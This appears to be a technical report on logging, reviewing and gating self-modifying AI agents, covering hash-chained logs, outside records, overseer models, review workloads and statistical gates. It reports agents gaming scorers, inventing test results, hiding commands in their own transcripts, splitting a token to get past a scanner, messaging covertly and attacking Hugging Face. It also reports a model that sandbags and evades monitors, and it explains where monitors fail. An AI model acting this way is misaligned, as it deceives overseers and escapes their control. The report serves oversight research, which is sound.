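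### Signatures and outside copies

A secret key can stop anyone who doesn't have it from rewriting the full log. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), each fingerprint depends on a secret key, the entry's number, its contents and the previous fingerprint. An editor without the key can't calculate valid replacement fingerprints, and the system caught all five kinds of edit in its tests. But checking the chain also requires the key, so anyone who can check the log can also forge it.

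With digital signatures, the log writer signs entries with a private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key but can't use it to sign new ones. The private key has to be kept where the agent can't read it, or the agent could sign a false history. Schneier and Kelsey developed a further protection for a machine that an intruder may take over. The log writer keeps replacing its key and destroying the old ones, so the intruder can't alter earlier entries without detection.

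None of this constrains an operator who controls the keys. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an organisation keeps a log entirely within its own systems, readers still have to trust the organisation. The remedy is to give someone else a copy, which can be very small. In the five-entry example, an outside party who kept only the number 087 could expose the full rewrite.

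An operator can send the latest fingerprint to a customer, an auditor or a public record. A fingerprint doesn't reveal the text of a long entry, so the operator can share it without sharing the log. *NovaFabric* uses a trusted timestamp, which is a signed statement from an outside service that a fingerprint existed at a certain time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* records fingerprints on a blockchain and keeps sensitive material off it.

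If the log writer sends a fingerprint every hour, someone could still rewrite up to an hour of entries before it sends the next one. For a self-modifying agent, it makes sense to send one just before protected code switches to a new generation. The log writer should include the number of entries with each fingerprint, so that the recipient can tell if someone has cut off the end of the log.

Hash chains also make it harder to remove secrets. Zhang and colleagues planned to strip access keys from their logs before publishing them. In a chained log, deleting a key from an old entry looks the same as tampering. The log writer should therefore remove access keys before it calculates the entry's fingerprint. It can store other confidential text separately and put only that text's fingerprint in the chain.

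### What an intact log leaves out

Signatures and hash chains protect the entries in a log, but they can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a hash-chained log for agents, with fingerprints stored on a blockchain. It explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, so it doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

Zhao proves that signing log entries cannot reveal a change that was left out of the log. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, an agent makes two approved changes and logs both. In the other, it makes and logs the same two changes, but also makes a third without approval and doesn't log it. Both histories produce the same log with the same signatures, so it is impossible to determine from the log alone which one happened.

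An operator needs a second record, one that the agent doesn't write, to support a claim that someone approved every change. A single change with no matching approval is enough to refute the claim, as long as the list of approvals is complete. If the server has lost part of that list, the missing approval may have existed, and Zhao treats the question as undecidable.

*Hearsay* (2026) describes a second record of this kind. A separate program, which the agent's scaffold doesn't control, logs every request to the model and every reply. Another program then compares this record with the scaffold's own log. Events that appear only in the outside record were omitted from the scaffold's log, and events that appear only in the scaffold's log were invented or rewritten. Zhao reports that the outside record exposed all 28 planted omissions and inventions, while a hash chain on the scaffold's log flagged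 none, because a scaffold can give an invented entry a valid fingerprint.

An outside record also has gaps. A record of model replies would have included the test results that the Darwin Gödel Machine invented, because the model wrote them. *Hearsay* argues more generally that such a record shows what the agent wrote, not whether it was true. A reader would need a record of the commands to find that no test had run.

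Commands can also have effects that the log doesn't record. If an agent starts a background program, the log may include the command but not what the program did afterwards. If the agent installs a software package, the log may include the package's name but not the code that ran. Operators can reduce these gaps by routing network traffic through a protected gateway and keeping copies of whatever the agent downloads.

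For changes to the scaffold, the files provide a second record. Protected code can fingerprint all the editable files each time a generation starts and compare the result with the last accepted log entry. A mismatch means a file changed without an entry. This check would miss an edit the agent made and reversed between two starts, as well as any memory the agent keeps elsewhere, such as in an online database.

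Small omissions from a log can prevent an exact reconstruction, even in a careful system. *L3M* adds a few notes to each request depending on which model will receive it, but doesn't log them. Rebuilding a request exactly therefore requires both the log and the version of the software that wrote the notes.

The log also can't show why the agent made an edit. It can preserve the reason the model wrote down, but that reason may not be reliable. The evidence and the prediction are more useful because a reviewer can check them against other entries. In the invented example, a reviewer can open the three failed tasks and see whether long search results contributed to the failures.

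### Changes to weights

Weight changes are the hardest to log, because a reader can learn almost nothing about how the model will behave from an exact record of the change. The household agent's edit, uvᵀ, was unusually compact. If the matrix had 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the edit could change 25 million numbers, but the 10,000 numbers in u and v would describe it exactly. After ordinary training, an exact record would require a full copy of the weights, which for the household agent's model would take 54 gigabytes at two bytes a weight.

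A log entry for a weight change should focus on how the change was made and what it did. It should contain fingerprints of the weights before and after, the training data, the code, the settings and the random seeds, along with results from the same tests on both versions. The operator should also keep a copy of the old weights, because repeating the training may not reproduce them. Small differences in the order of calculations can lead to different weights.

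Test results cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. The researchers measured whether the household agent finished its replies and its tasks. If the same edit had made the agent less careful about unusual instructions, for example, the log entry would not show it. When an edit changes a prompt, a reviewer can at least check the text for unexpected changes.

When an agent uses a model rented from a provider, the operator can't fingerprint the weights on the provider's computers, so the log can contain only the model name and version that the provider reports. If the provider updated the model under the same name, a reader might blame the resulting change in behaviour on the latest edit to the scaffold. Periodically rerunning an old generation on a few fixed tasks would help to separate the two causes.

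Robeyns and colleagues gave SICA a web page that displays every event in a run. They consider this page and the overseer a strong safeguard while the model's weights stay fixed, partly because they think it would be difficult, though not impossible, for such a model to hide messages in its written reasoning. If the weights change too, they write, such mechanisms "on their own, are clearly inadequate".

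They call for more research on other safeguards and suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks that each generation must pass. An operator who wants people to be able to read every change should keep the weights fixed during a run. If the agent needs new weights, the operator can treat them as a separate release with broader tests and its own approval.

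## Reading the log in time to act

An event log works as a control only if a person or program reads it in time to block, stop or reverse a change. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds in about two weeks, or roughly one every four hours. Someone who read its log once a week would find about 40 new rounds each time, and by Friday many later agents could have inherited a bad change made on Monday.

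### Before, during or after

Reviewing a change before it takes effect prevents the most harm. The operator has already paid for the proposal and the tests, and the agent may have done some damage while it worked on the edit, but no later generation depends on the change yet. The drawback is that waiting for reviews slows the agent down. An agent that needs four hours for each attempt can make 42 attempts a week, but only six if it has to wait a day for an answer after each one.

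Monitoring during the run lets the agent keep working. How much harm the agent can do before it is stopped depends on the total delay, which is the time until the next check plus the time needed to reach a judgement and stop the agent. An hour's delay may be fine for an edit that takes effect tomorrow, but it is too long to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

Investigating a run afterwards can guide a rollback and make the next run safer, but it can't prevent anything in the run it covers, and it can take a long time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack began on July 11, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research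 started investigating at OpenAI's offices on July 29, and METR published the results on August 26, 46 days after the attack began. This was a limited inquiry, and The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of such an incident to take weeks or months.

These agents' logs posed the same problem for readers, although the agents were not modifying themselves. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for each other on a shared server that supplied software packages. A transcript from June 26, 15 days before the attack, showed an agent finding such messages. An outage on July 4, not this transcript, set off OpenAI's security investigation. OpenAI replaced the server and restarted its experiments on July 7, and by the next day the agents were exchanging messages again.

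### SICA's overseer

SICA monitors its agent during a run with an overseer, a second language model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds by default and when certain key events occur. At each check, the overseer receives a diagram of which agents have called which, a shortened stream of their messages and tool calls, and its own notes from the previous check. It then fills in a form that covers whether the agent is making progress, whether it is looping, whom to notify and whether to cancel anything.

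The overseer's prompt tells it to use cancellation sparingly, because a replacement agent often has to start from scratch. The overseer must warn an agent at least once before cancelling it, and must explain the cancellation to the agent's parent. In Robeyns and colleagues' example, the overseer cancels a sub-agent that kept trying to install a program and had ignored an earlier warning.

Most of these instructions are about wasted effort. Only one is specific to self-modification: if the agent tries to test a new tool through its own running code, the overseer should tell it to launch the modified agent separately or write a test script. The prompt doesn't tell the overseer to check whether an edit weakens a safeguard, although Robeyns and colleagues note that an operator could tell it to cancel agents for other kinds of behaviour.

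They publish no figures on how often the overseer misses a problem or interrupts an agent that is working well. A self-modification can take an hour, during which the overseer makes 120 checks. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in that hour would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. Making the overseer less sensitive would reduce false alarms but cause it to miss more real problems.

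Thirty seconds is also long enough for an agent to do a lot. In one self-modification that Robeyns and colleagues reproduce, the agent edited files three times in 27 seconds, so all three edits could have fallen between two checks. The delay matters little for SICA's edits to itself, because they go into the next version and the overseer has time to catch up. It matters more when an agent messages outsiders or deletes files, because the overseer would find out too late to stop it.

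### Ouroboros and the review of its own core

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the same name that must pass a review before it changes itself. The agent can rewrite its prompts, its tools and the core program that runs them. It saves each set of edits as a commit in a version-control system, and later work runs on the new version.

Before a commit, ordinary code runs fixed checks, such as on version numbers and file sizes, and takes a fingerprint of the diff. A panel of language models then reviews the diff against a "constitution", a set of principles that the agent can't delete or replace wholesale. If too few reviewers respond, the system can't record a clean pass. After the review, the system takes the fingerprint again and abandons the commit if the diff has changed. The owner can also turn on another reviewer that checks the whole codebase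 for effects outside the diff.

All of these reviewers are models. A person chooses how strict the review is, sets a spending limit that the agent can't raise with its ordinary tools, and can stop everything with a command that a separate supervisor program handles before it reaches the agent.

The longest public test is of an Ouroboros agent called Hope, which has been running since February 2026. It talks with people by chat, voice, email and social media. They can suggest changes, but Hope decides which ones to make. By August 6, after 161 days, it had interacted with about 3,600 people and spent $110,600 on models. It had made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself, and its repository had 1,085 self-modification commits. Hope wrote 94.2% of the commits.

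The reviewers had recently blocked 63.5% of Hope's attempts. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't break these down by reason, so it is unclear how many were dangerous, buggy or just untidy. The rate also doesn't match the totals for the whole period. If every commit came from one reviewed attempt, the reviewers would have blocked only 437 of the 1,522 attempts, or 29%. The reviewers may have become stricter, Hope's proposals may have got worse, or the two counts may cover different things. An agent can also fix a blocked edit and resubmit it, so the rate doesn't show what share of ideas the reviewers permanently rejected.

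A block rate that high suggests that the panel isn't a formality, but it doesn't show that the panel blocks the right changes. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that model reviewers can have the same blind spots as the agent. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of serious faults. All three would miss only 0.8% of these faults if their misses were independent, but 20%, the same as a single reviewer, if they always missed the same ones.

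One of Hope's accepted changes affected the review process. Its in-depth reviews of its own code kept failing because the material was too long for the reviewing model. Hope traced the problem and replaced the code that assembled the material. The new code ranks files by how many connections they have to the rest of the program, so that the most central ones stay in. The repair was useful, but it also gave the agent some influence over what its reviewers read. They could now miss a fault in a file with few connections. It would be safer to have protected code select the material.

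A review of commits also doesn't cover what an agent does between them. Hope's working copy once lost almost all of its uncommitted files, and an existing rescue mechanism started before an operator reset the system. Razzhigaev and colleagues record no case in which Hope resisted a shutdown. These observations come from one agent with one history, so they are weak evidence about how other agents would behave under the same controls.

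### What a person found by reading

Program checks and model reviewers would have missed some faults that a person found in the Infinity Machine's logs. In one task, agents redesigned part of a computer chip to use less energy, and a scoring program simulated each design. Ganesan had to correct that program four times. At first it gave the original design the top score, which left no room for improvement. The simulator didn't set some internal signals, so the first detailed simulations produced no output. The program also counted design-rule violations from the first attempt at routing the wires instead of the last. Once those problems were fixed, the agents quickly reached the maximum score, so later runs could not score higher.

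None of these errors favoured a particular design, and a gate that compares two scores can't detect that both are wrong. Ganesan writes that each error would have led to wrong published numbers if a person had not read the logs.

Reading also exposed some of the agents' tricks, and Ganesan calls reading their notebooks "a cheap detector". In a contest to build the smallest neural network that can add numbers, agents claimed a network with a single adjustable number. They had turned four others into fixed constants in the code, where the scorer didn't count them, and they disclosed this when asked about risks for a reviewer. In a search for planets, an agent wrote in its notebook that some categories of signal had no limit on credit, then submitted 240 signals in one category and 39 in another. Agents gamed the scorers four times, and in these two cases they had described the trick before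 Ganesan noticed it in the scores.

Reading the log took little effort, partly because there was so little to read. The fourteen original research problems produced 104 recorded runs. In 39 of them, the agent improved on its starting solution, and eight of those 39 owed some or all of the gain to a faulty scorer. A person who read only the runs with improved scores would have seen all eight and skipped the other 65 runs. This is a good way to look for false gains, but it would miss an agent that did something harmful and scored badly.

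### More log than people can read

The Hugging Face investigators had far more material to read. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. There were also around 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. At 20 seconds per message, one person would need about 390 hours just to read the messages once, more than twice the 180 hours that three people would work in six ten-hour days.

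METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 worth of free model access during the investigation. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people then had to check. Some of the agents' mistakes were serious. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

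The AI readers also too readily adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One of the attackers had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved the change.

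METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have done the work in the time available. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, so it was reading about what its own copies had done. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

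Some of the attacking agents also tampered with their own records. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to make one command look like another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such disguised commands. All the ones the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but they show that an agent may have a reason to falsify a record if it expects someone to read it. This makes a separately written record more important.

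The reading is more manageable for one self-modifying agent, if people read only its edits. Hope made about 66 reviewed attempts a week. At 15 minutes each, reading them all would take one person 16.5 hours a week, or about two working days. At an hour each, it would be more than a full-time job. Ten such agents, at 15 minutes an edit, would require four people working full time.

Nobody could read everything Hope's models processed. The total was 79.7 billion tokens, most of it presumably the same text sent again with each call. Even if only 1% was new, reading that part at 250 words a minute, assuming three-quarters of a word per token, would take one person about 40,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work. People can read the text differences, but they need software to pick out the parts of the raw trace that matter.

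An operator can calculate in advance whether review will keep up. The backlog grows whenever the number of changes an agent makes each week, multiplied by the hours needed to review each one, is more than the hours reviewers have that week. With ten hours a week, a reviewer could read 40 of Hope's 66 weekly edits. The other 26 would add to the backlog, which would pass 100 after four weeks. The simplest remedy is to have protected code block new attempts while the backlog is above a set size.

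The reviewers' workload may also grow over time. Hyperagents can improve the procedure that proposes their changes, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of those improvements carry over to new kinds of task. They list human oversight among the precautions in their experiments, but the same number of reviewers will fall behind if a better procedure produces more changes, or changes that are harder to understand.

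### Monitoring a sequence of actions

Large laboratories already use models to monitor other models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why checking one action at a time is not enough. An internal model, built to work for long periods, tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it when it detected an access token, a code that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and had its program join them at runtime, so the whole token never appeared in one place. It openly described this in its comments and reasoning.

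OpenAI paused the model's internal use and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the model seems to be working around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test the monitor, OpenAI reran situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity.

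OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the reruns, so the improvement is hard to measure. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, but an operator could reasonably rate it as more than a minor lapse.

Reviewers of self-modifications face a similar problem when several edits look harmless one at a time. They should regularly compare the current generation with one from a few weeks earlier as well as with its parent.

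OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) describes a multi-stage system in which simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough, compute-intensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in the system. If the activity probably crosses a critical security boundary, the system pages staff. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

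Together, these targets allow about an hour between detection and a pause. That would usually be soon enough to stop the Darwin Gödel Machine before its next round, but it would have been too slow to stop the agents in the July incident from organising. Within three hours of the first message on their main message board, 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI has not said how often it meets these targets.

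The procedure's best feature is that work pauses by default when nobody can settle the question. A small operator can copy this by having protected code pause the run until morning if the only reviewer is asleep.

Operators who rent a model can't use detectors that inspect its internal activity, because those require access to the model itself. They can still pay for a second model to read the log. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If the same ratio held for cost, a $2,000 cap covering both would leave about $1,667 for the agent.

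### When the model's reasoning is harder to read

Many monitors rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. The model that split the access token described its plan in this reasoning, which made its intention easy to identify. Newer models may reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information.

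In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Gizmodo also quotes a finding from OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, that telling Astra a monitor is present can make it write much less reasoning. A self-modifying agent might find out about a monitor without being told, by reading the monitor's code in its own scaffold, which is a reason to keep that code where the agent can't read it.

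Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's design carries out part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language. OpenAI's researchers criticised the original news report as alarmist and said the company had limited its use of this design.

OpenAI's findings come mainly from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but a model that is harder to monitor could also receive fewer flags because the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour.

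This means that finding nothing suspicious in a log of the agent's reasoning is weaker evidence than it used to be. The reasoning is still worth reading, since a stated bad intention is useful information, but an operator shouldn't approve a change because the reasoning looks clean. Ganesan's lightweight detector has the same weakness, because it worked only when the agents disclosed what they were doing.

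When an agent edits its scaffold, people can still largely see what it did by checking its actions and the file differences. If an edit turns off a spending check, a reviewer can see the missing line whatever reason the agent gave, and a protected log still shows which commands ran.

The reply is less convincing for behaviour that depends on intention. An agent that deliberately fails some tests may run the same commands as one that can't solve them. According to The Stack, OpenAI's system card reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" for Astra at most lengths of output. If "full context" includes the model's actions as well as its reasoning, as the phrase suggests, seeing the actions did not make up for the loss. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

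A self-modifying agent can also switch to a model whose reasoning is harder to read. Razzhigaev and colleagues treat the choice of model as a configuration change that needs an audit, because an agent that chooses its own models can change its abilities, refusals and costs through what looks like a routine setting. An operator who relies on reading the agent's reasoning should also audit model changes.

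### Deciding who reads what

People can't read the whole log, and model reviewers aren't reliable enough to make the final decision on every change. An operator can divide the reviews between them according to how much damage a bad change could do and how easy it would be to undo.

| Change | Who reads it | When |
|---|---|---|
| New permissions, network access or credentials | A person | Before it takes effect |
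| A different model, or new weights | A person, with test results | Before it takes effect |
| The procedure that proposes changes, or the material that reviewers see | A person | Before it takes effect |
| Any edit with an unusually large change in score or cost | A person | Before it takes effect |
| Other edits to tools, prompts and workflow code | A model, with a person reading whatever it flags | Before it takes effect |
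| Notes in memory about past tasks, if the agent can't run them as code | A person reads a random sample | Within a week |

Protected code should sort changes by the files and permissions they affect. It shouldn't rely on the agent's own description, because the edit that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers looked like routine tidying. If a change fits two rows, the stricter one should apply. An edit also has to wait until the person responsible has read it.

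The screening model should preferably come from a different developer than the agent's model, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots. It should judge the text difference and the test results before it sees the agent's reason, because METR's AI readers tended to adopt the views of the agents they were reading about.

Sampling finds recurring faults more reliably than single ones. A person who reads a random 10% of changes has a 90% chance of missing any particular bad change. If 20 changes have the same fault, the chance of missing all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Sampling alone therefore suits only changes that individually do little harm and are easy to reverse.

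This rule could save a lot of time for an agent as active as Hope. Suppose that 7 of its 66 weekly attempts need a person's review and take half an hour each. The model screens the other 59 and flags six, which take a person 15 minutes each. A person also reads five of the 53 it passed, at 15 minutes each. Review would then take 6.25 hours a week instead of 16.5. These shares are assumptions, and an operator should replace them with figures from the first few weeks.

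Reading a few of the passed edits also checks the screening model. If a person finds a serious fault in one, the operator should have people read that kind of edit until the screening model can reliably catch the fault.

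## Harmful changes that stay within budget and appear in the log

A self-modifying agent can get worse even if its budget cap holds, its log is complete and people read it on time. The scorer and the gate determine which changes the agent keeps, and an agent can make a bad change that passes both for less than a dollar.

### Cheap ways to fool a scorer

Agents in the Infinity Machine gamed lenient scorers four times, usually after only one round of proposals. These agents were solving research problems, not editing themselves, but a gate for self-modifications depends on the same kind of scorer.

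| Task | What the agents submitted | Why it scored well | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest network that can add | A network with one adjustable number and four others written as constants | The scorer didn't count constants | Constants that act as adjustable numbers count |
| Largest seven-qubit quantum code | A candidate that wasn't a valid code | Near misses earned partial credit | Partial credit starts much closer to a valid code |
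| Planet search, first scorer | Dips in starlight of 500% to 1,200%, and about 90 easily found double stars | The scorer had no physical limits | Physical limits and tests for instrument faults |
| Planet search, second scorer | 240 one-off signals and 39 pairs | These categories had no limit on credit | Limits on both, and at least three events for a full claim |

The scoring rule for the quantum code looked reasonable. A code with more dimensions can store more information, and a valid one needs an error below one in a billion. Ganesan wanted to reward progress, so a candidate with K dimensions that missed this target with an error of r scored

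(K − 1) + 0.999 × (−log₁₀ r)/9.

One agent submitted a candidate with 25 dimensions and an error of 0.072, which is far from valid. It scored 24 + 0.999 × 0.127, or about 24.13, and so beat the best valid code, which had 24 dimensions and scored 24.

The session with the quantum code cost $1.33. The session with the adding network cost $0.89, and the agents reached their false record in two and a half minutes. The Infinity Machine's default cap of $4 a run would have allowed both sessions.

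### A score that pointed the wrong way

The agent that wrote the sorting task for the Infinity Machine reversed the task's scorer by mistake. The system gives 1 to the first number in a score range and 0 to the second, but the agent thought the second number was the target and entered "186 to 175". A network with 186 comparisons therefore scored 1.0, and the record network, with 180, scored 0.4545.

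The system's validation step confirmed that the scorer counted comparisons correctly, but did not confirm that making fewer comparisons earned a higher score, as intended. The agent that audited the task assumed that it did and calculated 0.545 for the record. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that 0.545 and 0.4545 didn't match, but didn't find out why.

The final check and the report use the highest-scoring solution, so a record-breaking network with 179 comparisons would have stayed in the archive unreported. A gate with the same fault would accept worse versions of an agent and reject better ones, and the log would accurately record a higher score each time.

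Ganesan recommends checking that results known to be better get higher scores. The task already had test cases with 180, 181 and 186 comparisons, so comparing their scores would have exposed the fault. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand in the chip-design task, but cancelled that session before any agent ran.

### Large steps on a small budget

A tighter cap would not necessarily have prevented large changes. On six problems for which Ganesan plotted every result, 16 of 47 scored proposals set a new best. All 16 came in the first or second round of a session, so a cap of two rounds per session would not have prevented any of them. One of the 16 improved a published record in quantum communication in 42 minutes, for $0.60.

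However, few sessions reached a third round. Judging by the published run counts, only about seven of the 47 proposals came that late. If these were as likely to succeed as earlier ones, the chance of all seven failing would still be 5%. The chip-design task is also an exception, because a proposal in the third round of its second session cut energy use by 32%.

Self-modification can also produce improvements late in a run. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which repeatedly rewrites the code of an AI research agent. It made 99 proposals over eight days and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. A cap that stopped it after ten steps would have allowed the first two changes and prevented the other five.

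### Small losses that add up

A gate can also let an agent decline slowly. As Ganesan describes it, the Infinity Machine's gate compares each new generation only with the current one, so permitted losses in score can add up and permitted cost increases can compound. Ten accepted changes that each lost the full 0.03 allowed would lower the score by 0.30, for example from 0.927 to 0.627. Five changes at the cost limit would make the agent about 7.6 times as expensive. The log would correctly record every change as within the limits.

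These sums are illustrative. The gate's settings also include a minimum gain of zero, which may rule out some of these losses. No self-modification has yet passed the gate.

Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the previous one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates bio-creep in medical software that makes predictions. It assumes that the manufacturer can propose any update, including harmful ones, and that the patient population stays the same.

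In one framework, an update is acceptable if it is no more than a set margin worse on any measure and better on at least one. Small losses can still add up under this rule. Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points, and each update to a diagnostic test raises the share of sick patients it detects by 0.1 points but also raises the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags by 3 points. After ten updates, the share of sick patients detected would be 1 point higher, and the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged would be 30 points higher.

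In the simulations, accuracy regularly declined under simple approval policies, including one that compared each update only with the latest approved version. Feng and colleagues also tested policies that limit the expected number or share of bad approvals over the whole series of updates. These policies controlled the decline and still approved most of the useful updates. The simulations covered prediction software, not agents, but repeated small losses add up the same way in both.

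A simple remedy for a self-modifying agent is to compare each new version with a fixed early one as well as with the latest. If s₀ and C₀ are the early version's score and cost, the gate could also require

s′ ≥ s₀ − 0.03 and C′ ≤ 2C₀.

With a starting score of 0.927, no accepted version could then have a measured score below 0.897, however many changes came before it. The early version must still be in the archive so the operator can rerun it if the test tasks change.

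This remedy protects only the starting level. An agent that had improved to 0.98 could slide back to 0.897 without breaking the rule, so a person should periodically review a newer version and make it the reference. Feng and colleagues also point out that comparing every update with the first version gives no guarantee about the rate of bad approvals, and an agent that keeps trying will eventually get a worse version through by luck.

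### Why repeated testing favours lucky versions

Suppose an agent makes 20 edits that have no effect, so every version still solves 40% of tasks. The scorer runs each version on 60 tasks. By chance, the best of the 20 will typically score about 52%. A gate that selects the highest score would record a gain of 12 percentage points even though the agent had not improved.

This can distort later rounds. If the gate keeps 52% as the score to beat, it may reject a version that really solves 45%. If the lucky edit was slightly harmful, every later version inherits the harm. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single false acceptance in AIDE² could derail the rest of the search, because the next round edits the accepted version.

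Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that a strict enough gate can prevent such mistakes under certain assumptions. Their gate accepts a change only if

V_new ≤ V_old − (2ε + τ).

V is a version's error rate on a set of validation tasks, and τ is the smallest real improvement the operator wants. ε is the most that a measured error rate could differ from the true one, for any version the agent could reach. The formula includes ε twice because the measured rate could be too high for the old version and too low for the new one. If ε is five percentage points and τ is one, the measured error rate has to fall by 11 points, which ensures that the true rate has fallen by at least one.

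The proof assumes that all tasks come independently from the same unchanging source and that the validation tasks are separate from the training tasks. The set of versions the agent could reach must be limited, and both that set and the gate's thresholds must be fixed before anyone sees the validation results. The agent must also be unable to weaken the gate. Under these conditions, the operator can reuse the same validation tasks for any number of changes. If someone adjusts the thresholds after seeing the results, the operator needs new tasks or another safeguard.

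The paper mainly discusses the limit on reachable versions. Its example is a program that sorts numbers into two groups using a polynomial and can add a higher power whenever this seems useful. Each addition lets the program fit its existing data at least as well as before. With powers up to ten, it can fit any labels on 11 numbers, even random ones, so a perfect fit would not show that it had learned anything. If the agent can keep adding powers forever, no fixed amount of data guarantees that good results will carry over to new cases.

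The coding equivalent is an agent that keeps adding rules to pass the visible tests. The versions it can reach by modifying itself could include almost any program. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, which contains no experiments, leaves open how to measure that range in a practical system.

Even a much simpler case requires a lot of tasks. Suppose an operator lists 100 possible versions in advance and wants a margin of error that holds for all their measured scores with 95% confidence. With 60 tasks, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives a margin of about 26 percentage points, so an edit would have to gain at least 53 points to pass. With 2,000 tasks, the required gain would be about nine points. These bounds allow for the worst case, so smaller gains may well be real, but a gate with 60 tasks can't guarantee it. A more practical approach is to confirm each promising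 change on fresh tasks, as the household agent's developers did with 256 reserved tasks, and to use each batch only once.

### What outlasts a capped run

A budget cap that resets with each run doesn't limit what the agent carries into the next run. An Infinity Machine run gets a new $4 budget, but it can also inherit prompts, tools, skills and a playbook from earlier runs. A bad note may cost a few cents to write and then affect every run that uses it.

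In the planet search, for example, the Infinity Machine merged all accepted claims into one shared catalogue after each round, and every agent in the next round built on it. One such catalogue scored 94.5 points with the first scorer but 30.5 with the corrected one, so about two-thirds of its credit had been false. Ganesan started a later session from a cleaned catalogue. Ending the agents' runs sooner would not have removed false claims already in the shared catalogue.

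A faulty scorer can also affect the agent's memory. When a run uses a note from the Infinity Machine's playbook, the result raises or lowers the system's confidence in that note, and recurring lessons can become skills. If the scorer rewards a trick, the system could become more confident in the advice that led to it. Fixing the scorer wouldn't automatically undo these changes to the memory.

After the chip-design task, Ganesan changed the system to save the scoring program's raw measurements and recalculate the score every time it reads them, so a corrected score range also applies to old results. An operator could extend this protection to memory. Each note in the playbook lists the runs that support it, so if someone finds a fault in a scorer, protected code could suspend every note that depends on the affected runs.

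Useless code persists too, and it can mislead reviewers. The final agent from AIDE² included a rule meant to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck. It penalised a solution according to how far its score was from the median of the top candidates. But the penalty never changed the order of the candidates, and when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on completed runs, it had not changed any choice. A reviewer reading the edit might have thought the agent now had a safeguard against lucky scores.

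### Hiding the scores from the agent

One way to address these problems is to grade agents on data they can't see. In AIDE², a research agent works on machine-learning and programming tasks, with a fixed amount of money for each. It sees a public score while it works, but when it finishes, the system grades its chosen solution on hidden data. A rewritten agent replaces the current one only if its average grade across tasks is higher.

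Over the eight-day run, the best average rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the same company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Because AIDE² chose its agents by these grades, luck may have inflated the final figure. Four outside benchmarks provide better evidence because they played no part in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on all four, although an earlier version from step 47 did better than the final one on two.

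Srikanth and colleagues also measured how often the agents gamed a score. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics processors, using a test that ran each program on its own. The researchers then put the results into complete training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. The original agent gamed the test in 55% of 38 cases, the version from step 47 in 39%, and the final version in 32%. The human-designed agent did so in 39%.

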